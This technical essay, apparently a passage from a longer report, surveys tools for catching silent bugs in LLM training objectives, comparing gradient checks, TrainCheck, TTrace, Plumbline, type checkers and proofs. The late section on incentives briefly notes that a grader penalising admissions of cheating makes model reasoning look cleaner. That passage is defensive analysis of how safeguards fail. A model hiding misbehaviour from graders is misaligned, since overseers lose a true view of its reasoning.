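A *finite-difference check* tests a gradient by nudging an input in both directions and measuring the slope between the two results. In the DPO example, the loss is 0.55862 at a margin of 2.9 and 0.55011 at 3.1, giving a slope of about −0.0426, which matches the correct derivative. Code with the wrong weight would give −0.0574. The check needs high precision because rounding can hide the effect of a small nudge, so *torchtest2* runs its version on a 64-bit copy of the model. One of the 20 realistic bugs written to evaluate that tool is a hand-written gradient with a missing factor. *torchtest2* caught it, but a test of whether the model can memorise one batch and a monitor of training symptoms missed it.

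If the objective is an average over random samples, this check can't detect a missing score-function part, as the KL penalty showed. Applying the nudge to the exact average, in a case small enough to calculate, solves this. In the KL example with two answers, the policy gave answer A a probability of 0.8 and the reference policy gave it 0.5. The exact divergence is 0.2069 when the policy's probability is 0.81 and 0.1792 when it is 0.79, so the slope is about 1.39. Code that differentiates the plain estimate fails the check because its average gradient is 0, and code that differentiates the variance-reduced estimate fails because its average gradient is 1.875.

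### Ready-made checks

*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presents TheDeepChecker, an early tool that automates such checks. Its developers collected common mistakes in training programs, identified the property each one violates, and wrote routines to test for the violations during training.

*torchtest2* runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model and a single batch of data. It tests, for example, whether every trainable parameter receives a gradient, whether the optimiser has all the parameters, and whether one example's output depends on the others in its batch. Its developer injected 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool. *torchtest2* caught 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for the training monitor, 40% for an older set of checks, and 22% for the one-batch memorisation test. Eleven of the 191 unmodified models also failed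 a check in the main run, though some of those failures pointed to real defects. The median time for a full check of a model was about a second.

The commonly recommended test of whether a model can memorise one batch did poorly, because a model can pass it while ignoring its attention mask or mixing information between examples. *torchtest2* found that several published models in Hugging Face's library ignore the mask, so padding changes their predictions. It also found a bug in an image model, GCViT, that makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in the batch.

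The 78% detection rate is for bugs that someone designed to be visible in a model. The tool could detect few of the real bugs described earlier, because most were in the code around the model.

### Rules learned from correct programs

TrainCheck, described in *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), monitors that surrounding code while training runs. To derive the rules it checks, it runs example programs that are known to work and records their library calls and every change to the model and optimiser. It then generates candidate rules of a few general forms, keeps those that the records support, and infers the conditions under which each one applies. One rule is that an optimiser step must change the model's parameters.

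The motivating case is BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. Each GPU held a full copy of some small layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of these layers' gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. TrainCheck learned from a run on two GPUs that the copies must match, and in a reproduction of the bug it raised an alarm one step after the first faulty update.

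Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors and ran several kinds of detector on each:

| Detector | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size, combined | 2 |
| Shape constraints (PyTea and NeuRI) | 1 |

TrainCheck caught 18 faults, each within one training step of when it occurred. Its reports identified the exact cause of ten and came close for the other eight. It missed a corrupted checkpoint and a run that stopped early because its steps were miscounted. On correct programs, its false alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six examples. It also helped find six new bugs.

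This is the most direct comparison available between shape checks and run-time checks, and the shape checks did badly. But most of the errors come from frameworks and few from users' own code, and some are hardware faults that no type could prevent. TrainCheck can also miss errors in the objective. To save space, it records a fingerprint of each tensor instead of the numbers, which shows whether two tensors are equal but not whether a value has the right sign. If a team flipped the sign of its reward, the program would make the same calls in the same order and the parameters would still change, so TrainCheck would probably miss the error.

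### Comparing one step with a simpler version

Comparing a training run with a reference run does check the numbers. TTrace (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a system built for distributed training, runs one training step on many GPUs and the same step on a single GPU, with identical parameters and data. It records the inputs and outputs of each part of the model, along with the gradients, and compares the values from the two runs. The later version of the system is called nnTrace.

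The two runs never agree exactly because they add numbers in different orders. To find out how much disagreement is normal, TTrace reruns the single-GPU version with random changes to its input, about the size of a rounding error. The effect at each layer shows how far rounding errors can grow. In two plotted examples, real bugs caused differences of around 100 times the rounding unit, far above the normal level. Once TTrace finds a discrepancy, it feeds the same values into each part of both versions, so an error in one part can't spread to the next and the faulty part stands out.

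TTrace detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and a related library, and three new ones. Two of the known bugs scaled the loss incorrectly. TTrace detected another in 54 seconds, while a developer comparing loss curves would have needed 6 hours and 40 minutes of training to see a 3% difference.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues decided against using a solver to prove the two versions equal, because custom GPU code is hard to turn into formulas and the resulting equations can take too much computation to solve. TrainVerify shows that such proofs are possible for large models if one assumes that the GPU code is correct. TTrace runs that code, so it can catch bugs in it, but only those that appear with the inputs and settings tested.

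### Plumbline's references and rules

A single-GPU version is a poor reference if it uses the same faulty model code. This is especially likely with newly released models, because a framework's code for them is also new. Wen and colleagues therefore require that no reference in Plumbline come from the code under test. Their references include the files in a model's official release, recomputed values, and known mathematical results.

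| Part of the run | Reference | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and loss mask | The model's official chat template and tokenizer | Exact match for every example |
| Loading the model | The original checkpoint | Exact match |
| Saving and resuming | The state at the moment of saving | Identical bits on every GPU |
| Exporting the model | The original checkpoint, after one step with a learning rate of 0 | Identical bits |
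| Loss and optimiser update | A recomputation in higher precision | Equal within rounding, and an injected fault must fail |
| One training step | The model's own published code, run on a CPU | Gradient error at most four times the measured noise |
| Whole run | The published training recipe | Follows the recipe and trains stably |

Some of these checks are simple. Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN, so any parameter the loader skips stays NaN and is easy to spot. Training one step with a learning rate of 0 should leave the model unchanged, so any difference in the exported file comes from the export.

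For the check of one training step, Plumbline computes

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

for each group of layers, where $g$ is the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's. If the sign is flipped, $s$ is 2. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash gradient that was eight times too large gives 7. The noise is the larger of two differences, one between two identical runs and one between the reference's 16-bit and 32-bit results. Runs without a known defect stayed below 3.44 times the noise, and steps that failed because of a known defect were at 4.35 times or more. The limit of 4 separated them, but narrowly, so a new model could still cause a false alarm or hide a small defect.

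### How agents run the checks

AI coding agents operate Plumbline under human supervision. For a new model, an agent reads the official release and the framework's documentation, plans which checks and settings to run, and tries the jobs on a CPU. A human reviewer approves the plan. Each version of Plumbline fixes the rules for passing, so the agent can't loosen a limit to make a check succeed.

When a check fails, the agent forms a hypothesis from the job's records and looks for the test that could refute it with the least compute. In one case, training on eight machines ran out of memory. The agent reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes and traced it to an attention operation whose memory use grew with the square of the text length. Finding the cause took about half an hour of one machine's time. A second agent then reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and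 the reviewer confirms it.

### What Plumbline found

The 61 problems fall into seven groups:

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers failed when split over GPUs, or with packed texts or different GPU code | 14 | 6 |
| Failures at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Lost or misapplied optimiser updates | 7 | 4 |
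| Resumed training differed from the saved state | 5 | 5 |
| Conversion changed the model | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 |

Comparing single parts with a reference first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems. Agents found two by reading code, and whole training runs revealed one. Whole runs were more useful for loud failures and first revealed 20 of them.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the weakness of whole runs. Plumbline starts with the checks that need no training, so those checks have more chances to find a problem first. Its whole-run check also tests for stability and not the value of the loss, so the run with transposed experts passed despite its starting loss of 17.08. At least 16 silent problems were in runs that passed, which is stronger evidence that whole runs are weak checks.

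Data and mask errors were the largest group of silent bugs. The GLM-5.3-Flash mask left out the end-of-reply token, but the loss fell as usual because the model still learned the words of each reply. The check of tokens and labels can find such an error, which types miss. It only compares two lists, so it can run on a CPU before training starts. In DPO, the same mask would drop the end token from both log-ratios, and the policy would learn nothing from a preference for stopping at the right point.

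A subtler bug appeared when a GLM-5.3-Flash training run resumed without the optimiser's step count. The missing count changed the loss by up to 3.7% compared with an uninterrupted run, whereas repeats of the uninterrupted run stayed within 0.02% of one another. Few engineers would notice a 3.7% change without a second run for comparison.

Plumbline's study covers supervised training on chat, reasoning and long documents. It recomputes the ordinary next-token prediction loss, so the results don't show how often preference losses, rewards or KL penalties are wrong. But DPO uses the same tokenizers, masks, loaders and optimisers, and also loads a reference policy. A team could extend Plumbline by recomputing the DPO loss from the models' log-probabilities.

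The approach also depends on having a reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation at the versions tested, so Plumbline could not check its layers. And if the framework runs the same code as the reference, a bug in that code affects both, and the comparison can miss it.

### How many ordinary bugs do type checkers catch?

In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr measured how many bugs type checkers would catch in ordinary software. They took a random sample of 400 fixed bugs from 398 JavaScript projects. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines, and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript, allowing at most ten minutes per bug. Each checker caught 15% of the bugs. No comparable study has measured how many bugs in training objectives a type checker would catch.

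*An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with the type checker mypy on defects from 210 Python projects. A defect counted as caught only if the annotated code failed the type check before the fix and passed after it. mypy caught 15% of the defects that were errors in the code, or 11% of all defects.

*The Power of Types* (2024) reports that a type checker found 4.95% of real Python bugs in unannotated code, and estimates that annotations would raise this to between 15% and 18%. In a smaller study summarised in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025), three type checkers together caught 14 of 40 bugs (35%) from ten Python projects without extra annotations. Tools can also miss errors that are plainly about types. Of the 68 real type errors collected in *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection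 for Python* (Oh and Oh, 2024), existing tools together found 16 and the paper's own tool found 34.

The 15% figure may be too low for ordinary software. All these bugs had become public, and many had survived testing and review, so the studies leave out mistakes that a type checker would have flagged as the programmer typed. But the researchers knew where each bug was and how it was fixed, which made it easier to add the right annotation.

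For loss functions, the 15% figure could be too high or too low, depending on the types used. A typical bug in the Python study is a database search that finds nothing and returns `None`, which the program then passes to a function that expects a dictionary. In the JavaScript study's example, a function adds the number 3 to the text "0" and gets "30". In both, a value has the wrong type, whereas a loss with a missing minus sign is still a tensor, the same type as the correct loss. Khan and colleagues found that mypy regularly missed defects that were fixed by changing a value. An ordinary type checker would therefore probably catch well under 15% of objective bugs. Types designed for the purpose, such as `Reward`, `Loss` and `Preferred`, could catch more, but nobody has run the same experiment with them.

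### Coverage, cost and timing

| Approach | What a pass covers | Main cost | When it finds a bug | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Every input and branch in the checked code, for errors the types can express | Annotations and wrappers | While the programmer writes the code | Correct labels |
| Proofs | Every input that meets the theorem's conditions | Writing the specification and proof | Before the run | The specification and trusted base |
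| Property tests and gradient checks | The inputs tried | A few lines per property | Before the run, in seconds | A list of properties |
| Comparison with a reference | The settings and data tried | Building the reference and matching up the values | Usually after one step | An independent, correct version |
| Learned rules (TrainCheck) | The run as it happens | Recording calls and changes throughout the run | Within about a step of the fault | Correct example programs |
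| Loss curves | The run as it happens | Almost nothing extra | After hours or days, if at all | Knowing the expected loss |

Tests and reference comparisons have a large advantage over proofs because they run the real program, including its GPU code, rounding and data, but types and proofs can cover cases that nobody thought to run.

### Are tests enough?

The case for relying on tests is strong for DPO. The core of the loss is one line, so checking five properties and one known value leaves little room for a mistake in it. The tests work on existing code in any library, without requiring the team to wrap its tensors or learn a proof assistant. A test checking that a higher score lowers the loss would probably have caught OpenAI's sign flip before the overnight training run.

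The main objection to tests is that they cover only what they run. If a fault appears for one input in 10,000, a test with 100 random inputs will miss it 99% of the time. The swap test above covers only log-probabilities between −100 and 0, so the margin never goes below −200. Code that overflows in 32-bit arithmetic at a margin of −887 would pass, and a proof about real numbers would also miss the overflow. A 32-bit version of the test with a wider range of inputs would expose it, but the test's author has to think of both changes.

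Combinations of settings are harder to test. TRL's KL penalty bug originally required three changes from the default settings, so a test suite that changes one setting at a time would never have triggered it. Plumbline also mostly varies one setting at a time, with a few combinations, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten settings with two values each give 1,024. A strict shape annotation on the KL correction covers every combination.

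Testing only the source program also isn't enough if the team trains with a compiled version. Li and colleagues studied 116 bugs that make PyTorch's compiler silently produce wrong results. The five existing testing tools they tried missed every bug in the stage that converts a Python program into a graph. But by using a language model to modify existing test cases, they found 23 new bugs. Types and proofs about the source program wouldn't have found any of them, because the source was correct.

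Reference comparisons can miss a mistake that has spread to both implementations. Tang and Munos found the faulty KL gradient in published pseudocode that later papers had borrowed. Two libraries that follow that pseudocode will produce matching gradients. The exact calculation for the two-answer case doesn't depend on either library, so it would show that both gradients are wrong.

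## What keeps training teams from adopting these tools?

Most of the checks described so far exist as working software, and many are free. But the open libraries that teams use for preference training and reinforcement learning apply few of them to training objectives.

### What the open libraries check today

TRL is the most popular of these libraries. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the first stable version in March, reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month, compared with about 100,000 monthly downloads for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. In June, Repo Grade, a website that automatically scores code repositories, found that TRL's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) go through tests and a linter, which flags untidy or suspicious lines. It found no type checker, though its automated search could have missed one. The site still gave TRL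 100 out of 100 for its automatic checks because it treats type checking as optional.

verl runs the type checker mypy on part of its code. A contributor, frrad (2025), added it for a single file, the one with the loss functions, and made the settings "very permissive". A copy of verl's settings from May 2026 also covers the reward code and the algorithm settings, and switches off mypy's errors everywhere else.

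The loss functions are the right place to start, but their types are too coarse to prevent bugs in an objective. For example, verl declares a policy loss as a function whose first four inputs are all `torch.Tensor`. Only comments identify them as the old policy's log-probabilities, the current policy's log-probabilities, the advantages and the mask.

Suppose a caller swaps the current and old log-probabilities, and mypy accepts the code. Before clipping, PPO's loss for a token is minus the advantage times the ratio of the current probability to the old one. On the first update the two policies are identical, so with an advantage of 1 the loss is −1 in either order. But its derivative with respect to the current log-probability is −1 in the correct order and +1 in the wrong one, so the swapped code makes good answers less likely.

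verl's separate *Type Annotation and Docstring Coverage* workflow checks on each pull request whether the code has annotations, which doesn't show that they are correct. For example, one function in the loss file annotates the discount factor `gamma` as a tensor, but the function's description lists it as an ordinary number.

Of these libraries, Open Instruct has the most thorough documented checks. According to its contributing guide, the project runs Astral's *ty*, a type checker that was still in beta in August, on its main code. It also tests its DPO and GRPO code on a GPU and does a short GRPO training run before accepting any change, plus a DPO run if the change affects DPO files. The single-GPU DPO script takes about two minutes, which is long enough to reveal a crash, but it would reveal a reversed sign only if somebody had written down which way the numbers should move.

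Less is known about the large laboratories, which mostly keep their training code private. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would buy Astral, the company behind ty, as Simon Willison noted in *3 posts tagged “ty”*. Astral also makes two other popular Python tools, so the purchase is weak evidence about how OpenAI checks its reward code. The accidental exposures of reasoning to graders at both Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence, because they show that neither company had a check at the time that reliably covered all its graders.

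### Where Python gets in the way

Code for DPO often runs the preferred and rejected answers through the model together, so a batch of $B$ pairs contains $2B$ answers. The natural annotation is `Tensor[[2 * B]]`. If Python evaluates that annotation while the program runs, the program crashes with an error, because an ordinary type variable can't be multiplied by 2.

Pyrefly's developers offer two ways around this. One is to postpone the evaluation of annotations, as the import line at the top of the annotated DPO loss does, but this doesn't help a run-time checker, which has to evaluate an annotation to use it. The other is a patched type variable that allows arithmetic, but it doesn't work with Python's newer syntax for generic functions, because that syntax creates its own type variables.

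jaxtyping avoids the error by putting the axis names in a string. Pyrefly can read jaxtyping's annotations, but jaxtyping can't read Pyrefly's, so a team that wants both kinds of check from one set of annotations has to use the string form. Pyrefly's developers call that form heavier than their own and report that its users aren't excited by it. They have a competing syntax to promote, but string annotations are clumsy, and some shapes are awkward in any notation. Pock and colleagues found that for the transpose of a tensor with an unknown number of axes, the best available description was `reverse(s)`, where `s` is the original shape.

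PyTorch's thousands of operations are less of an obstacle than they seem. Its compiler already uses "fake" versions of operations, which compute only the shape of the output, and Pyrefly's developers copied the idea. By November 2026, Pyrefly offered ready-made shape descriptions for PyTorch, NumPy and JAX. A team still has to describe any operations it has written itself and turn on shape checking. Pyrefly doesn't show shape errors in its basic mode, which is the default for a project with no type-checker settings.

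### Values that lose their types

A type checker can report no errors simply because the code has few types. Pyrefly has a separate command that measures how much of the code is typed. In an example from its developers, an ordinary check of a small module would report no errors, although the module has complete types for only three of the five items that could have them.

verl has this problem in the file where it checks most carefully. verl's settings tell mypy not to follow imports, and mypy gives everything from a skipped module the type `Any`. This includes PyTorch, so `torch.Tensor` in a signature accepts any value at all. That may be why the wrong type for `gamma` survived. If a programmer defined `Reward` and `Loss` in a separate file, they would become interchangeable too, unless mypy was checking that file in the same run. verl also looks up its advantage estimators by name in a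 table whose entries have the type `Any`, which turns off checking for anyone who calls an estimator that way.

PyTorch's type checking also has gaps. The copy of its mypy settings in Android's source code, which may be out of date, exempts many modules. According to a comment in the settings, PyTorch excludes one of them because part of it is "annoying to type".

Closing such gaps also takes negotiation, so even a small correction can take up several people's time. During work on frrad's change, the type check caught a real mistake: a loss function was declared to take the algorithm settings, but it read fields that those settings didn't contain. frrad didn't know the right type and wrote `Any`, but an AI reviewer objected that this undermined the purpose of the check. frrad then added the missing fields to the settings. A maintainer rejected this because the fields duplicated existing settings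 and the change could break other people's training recipes. They took a week to agree on a final version, in which the loss file names a different settings class.

Other projects show that research code can have thorough type annotations. Marin, an open project that builds language models, asks contributors to put type hints on every variable, argument and return value.

### Code that keeps changing

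Teams have to keep annotations and proofs up to date with the code they describe. Between July 2025 and April 2026, verl received about a dozen new issues and pull requests a day. GitHub numbers both in one series, which went from 2,614, frrad's pull request, to more than 5,880 in that time.

TRL's developers avoid shared base classes and accept duplicated code because training methods change so quickly. Reward models looked essential in PPO, became optional with DPO, and then returned in a different form, as programs that check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Hugging Face concludes that any abstraction built around the original reward model would have been obsolete twice by now. Large parts of TRL's trainers for GRPO and RLOO, a closely related method, therefore match almost line for line. Hardly anyone used TRL's early attempt at a common interface for judging model outputs.

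This is a good argument against types that fix how the parts of a trainer fit together. It is much weaker against the types `Reward` and `Loss`, because all these methods still have to turn something desirable into a number that the optimiser lowers. Duplication also makes checking harder, because a bug in the duplicated lines is likely to be in both trainers and a test of one doesn't run the other.

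Compatibility is a more practical worry. Two other libraries, Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on TRL, and even a renamed argument can break them. TRL could use wrapper types inside its loss code without affecting anyone, but if its public functions stopped accepting plain tensors, thousands of users would have to change their programs.

### Specialist labour, and no agreed specification

Proofs take the most work of these tools. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, reported in 2009 that its proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the proof tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. A preference loss is far less code, but few machine-learning engineers can write Lean, and teams may stop using a method before its proof is finished.

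Someone also has to decide what to prove, and published formulas are less precise than they look. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can be calculated in two ways. For two answers with rewards 0 and 1, averaging the squared deviations over both answers gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of ±1. The common correction for small samples, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of answers, gives a standard deviation of 0.71 and advantages of ±0.71. verl's main GRPO code applies this correction, which is PyTorch's default. With 16 answers, the difference is only about 3%.

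A group with a single answer is a harder case, because the formula gives 0/0. In this case, verl's main GRPO code uses the raw reward as the advantage. verl also implements a variant that gives an advantage only to the best answer in a group, and that code stops with an error. Either choice is defensible, but a team would have to write one down before it could prove the code correct.

The same file lists 14 ways to estimate advantages, and one setting switches the scaling of advantages between GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's. The RLHF Book lecture presents the choice between averaging per answer, per token or by a fixed length as a trade-off. With no agreed specification, the libraries often borrow from each other. verl's *Trainer Interface* notes that the PPO loss is adapted from TRL's, and Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO turns off the KL penalty, citing a comment on a verl pull request as the reason.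 This borrowing makes comparing verl with TRL a weaker test than it looks.

A team can still write its own specification. The specification needs to define only the method the team is about to run, and it can fit on a page.

### Silent bugs are cheap to ignore

Teams can see the week an engineer spends on checks more easily than the harm from a missed bug in the training objective. Such a bug often lowers a benchmark score by a few points, and the team has no correctly trained model to compare with. The DeepSpeed bug that dropped micro-batches remained in the code for more than a year, and it lowered scores by about five points in tests by Limozin and colleagues.

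Suppose a training run costs \$200,000 and the checks cost \$5,000 per run. The checks pay for themselves if they save one run in 40. But the team will count a run as saved only if it learns that the run would have been bad, and a silent bug produces no visible sign of that.

Researchers also tend to look for bugs when results disappoint them. The groups that proposed mixed-policy training had little reason to look for bugs in a baseline their method had beaten.

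Some bugs may even look like improvements. A KL penalty that has no effect leaves the policy free to optimize the reward, and a grader that penalizes admissions of cheating makes the reasoning look cleaner. A team that judges runs by their scores could be pleased with both results. This is the worst part of the incentive problem for alignment, because a safeguard can fail while the team's scores improve.

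Review practices don't correct for this. In its pull request template, verl asks contributors for experimental results, such as training curves, when automatic tests can't cover a change to an algorithm. Those results are reasonable evidence that a method works, but a falling loss is weak evidence that the code matches the formula. Hugging Face, which complains that training is "too often driven by vibes", plans to have TRL print warnings during a run, for example when all the answers in a group get almost the same reward. Such warnings would help with unhealthy runs, but this one could miss a reversed sign, because rewards can still vary normally in a run with that bug.

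The incentives are better for a shared library than for a single team, because one check in TRL protects everyone who uses that code. But most of the benefit goes to people other than the maintainers who do the work.

### What coding agents change

Adding shape annotations to a model is mechanical work that agents do well. The agents that ported models for Pyrefly's developers at first assumed that the type system couldn't express certain shapes, but they succeeded once the developers told them to try. The developers then wrote instructions that let an agent port a model, grade its own type coverage, study other ported models and decide whether to continue. Pyrefly's documentation now recommends using an agent this way for most existing PyTorch projects.

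This is strong evidence that heavy syntax is no longer much of a barrier for model definitions. The developers haven't published a similar trial on loss functions and training loops.

Agents could reduce the cost of proofs even more. Lean's kernel rejects a wrong proof, so an agent can fail hundreds of times without anyone reading the attempts. A person still has to read the definitions, the theorem and any axioms, but the DPO specification in Lean takes fewer than 30 lines. The cost of such a proof is unknown, since nobody seems to have published one. Prices for AI-written proofs of other software would be only a rough guide, because much of the difficulty here is in connecting the proof to PyTorch and the GPU.

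Coding agents also write training code. verl's repository has folders of settings or instructions for several of them, and TRL's has instruction files too. If agents produce more code than people have time to read, human review will catch a smaller share of the mistakes, and automatic checks will become more valuable because they run on every change. *Editing Agent Instructions*, from the related project verl-omni, recommends responding to an agent's one-off mistake with a lint rule, an automatic check or a test rather than another written instruction.

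An agent may write a specification that repeats a mistake in the code. Suppose an agent had annotated TRL while the library still had the KL penalty bug. The code multiplied a $(B, T)$ table of estimates by a ratio of shape $(B, 1)$. The annotation `Tensor[[B, 1]]` describes that ratio accurately, so Pyrefly would accept it, type coverage would go up, and a later reader would think the bug was deliberate.

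A Lean proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. If an AI agent wrongly treats DPO as having no reference policy, it can leave the reference-policy terms out of both the code and the theorem, and the proof will still succeed. Agents reduce the work of writing a specification much more than the work of checking that it is right.

A team can reduce this risk by having someone write the specification from the paper without seeing the code. A second agent could write it, although two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Working out a few values by hand is a further check that takes little effort.

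### An order of adoption

Wrapper types are a sensible first step. A programmer can add `Reward`, `Loss` and the `Preferred` and `Rejected` tags to one loss file in a day or so, and should then turn on the type checker for the code that calls it. The best argument against adding them holds for the loss function by itself, where a handful of property tests finds the same swaps, and missing minus signs as well, without changing any signatures. The types are more useful in the calling code, which tests of the loss function never run.

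*Run-time shape checks* add about one line of code per argument. Most shape errors crash the program even without these checks, and the wrong masks and tokens in Plumbline's results would have passed them. A team should therefore limit the checks to functions that combine values of different shapes, such as one number per answer with one number per token, because broadcasting can hide a mistake there.

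*Restricted access for reward code* is the next step for any team that wants to keep the chain of thought from its graders. For most graders, it is enough to pass them an object without a `reasoning` field, so teams can usually postpone full information-flow labels.

*Static shape types* take more work, even with an agent. They work best in model definitions, where a mistake is likely to cause a crash anyway. They often can't determine sizes after a mask selects the answer tokens, which is where the objective begins. It would be better to start by annotating loss functions that return one loss per pair than to annotate the whole model first.

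Distributed types and automatically derived gradients require a team to change how it writes its training code. The best argument against both is that a single-GPU comparison and the exact two-answer calculation can catch the same kinds of bug with less effort. Most teams should run those tests first. Distributed types are worth the change for people who maintain a parallel training framework, because no test suite can cover every way of splitting a model.

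Proofs should come last, because the theorem would be about a Lean version of the loss while PyTorch runs a different version, and the team might abandon the method within months. They are more worthwhile for code that many people share and that rarely changes, such as log-softmax, the core DPO loss or the rule for combining averages across micro-batches.
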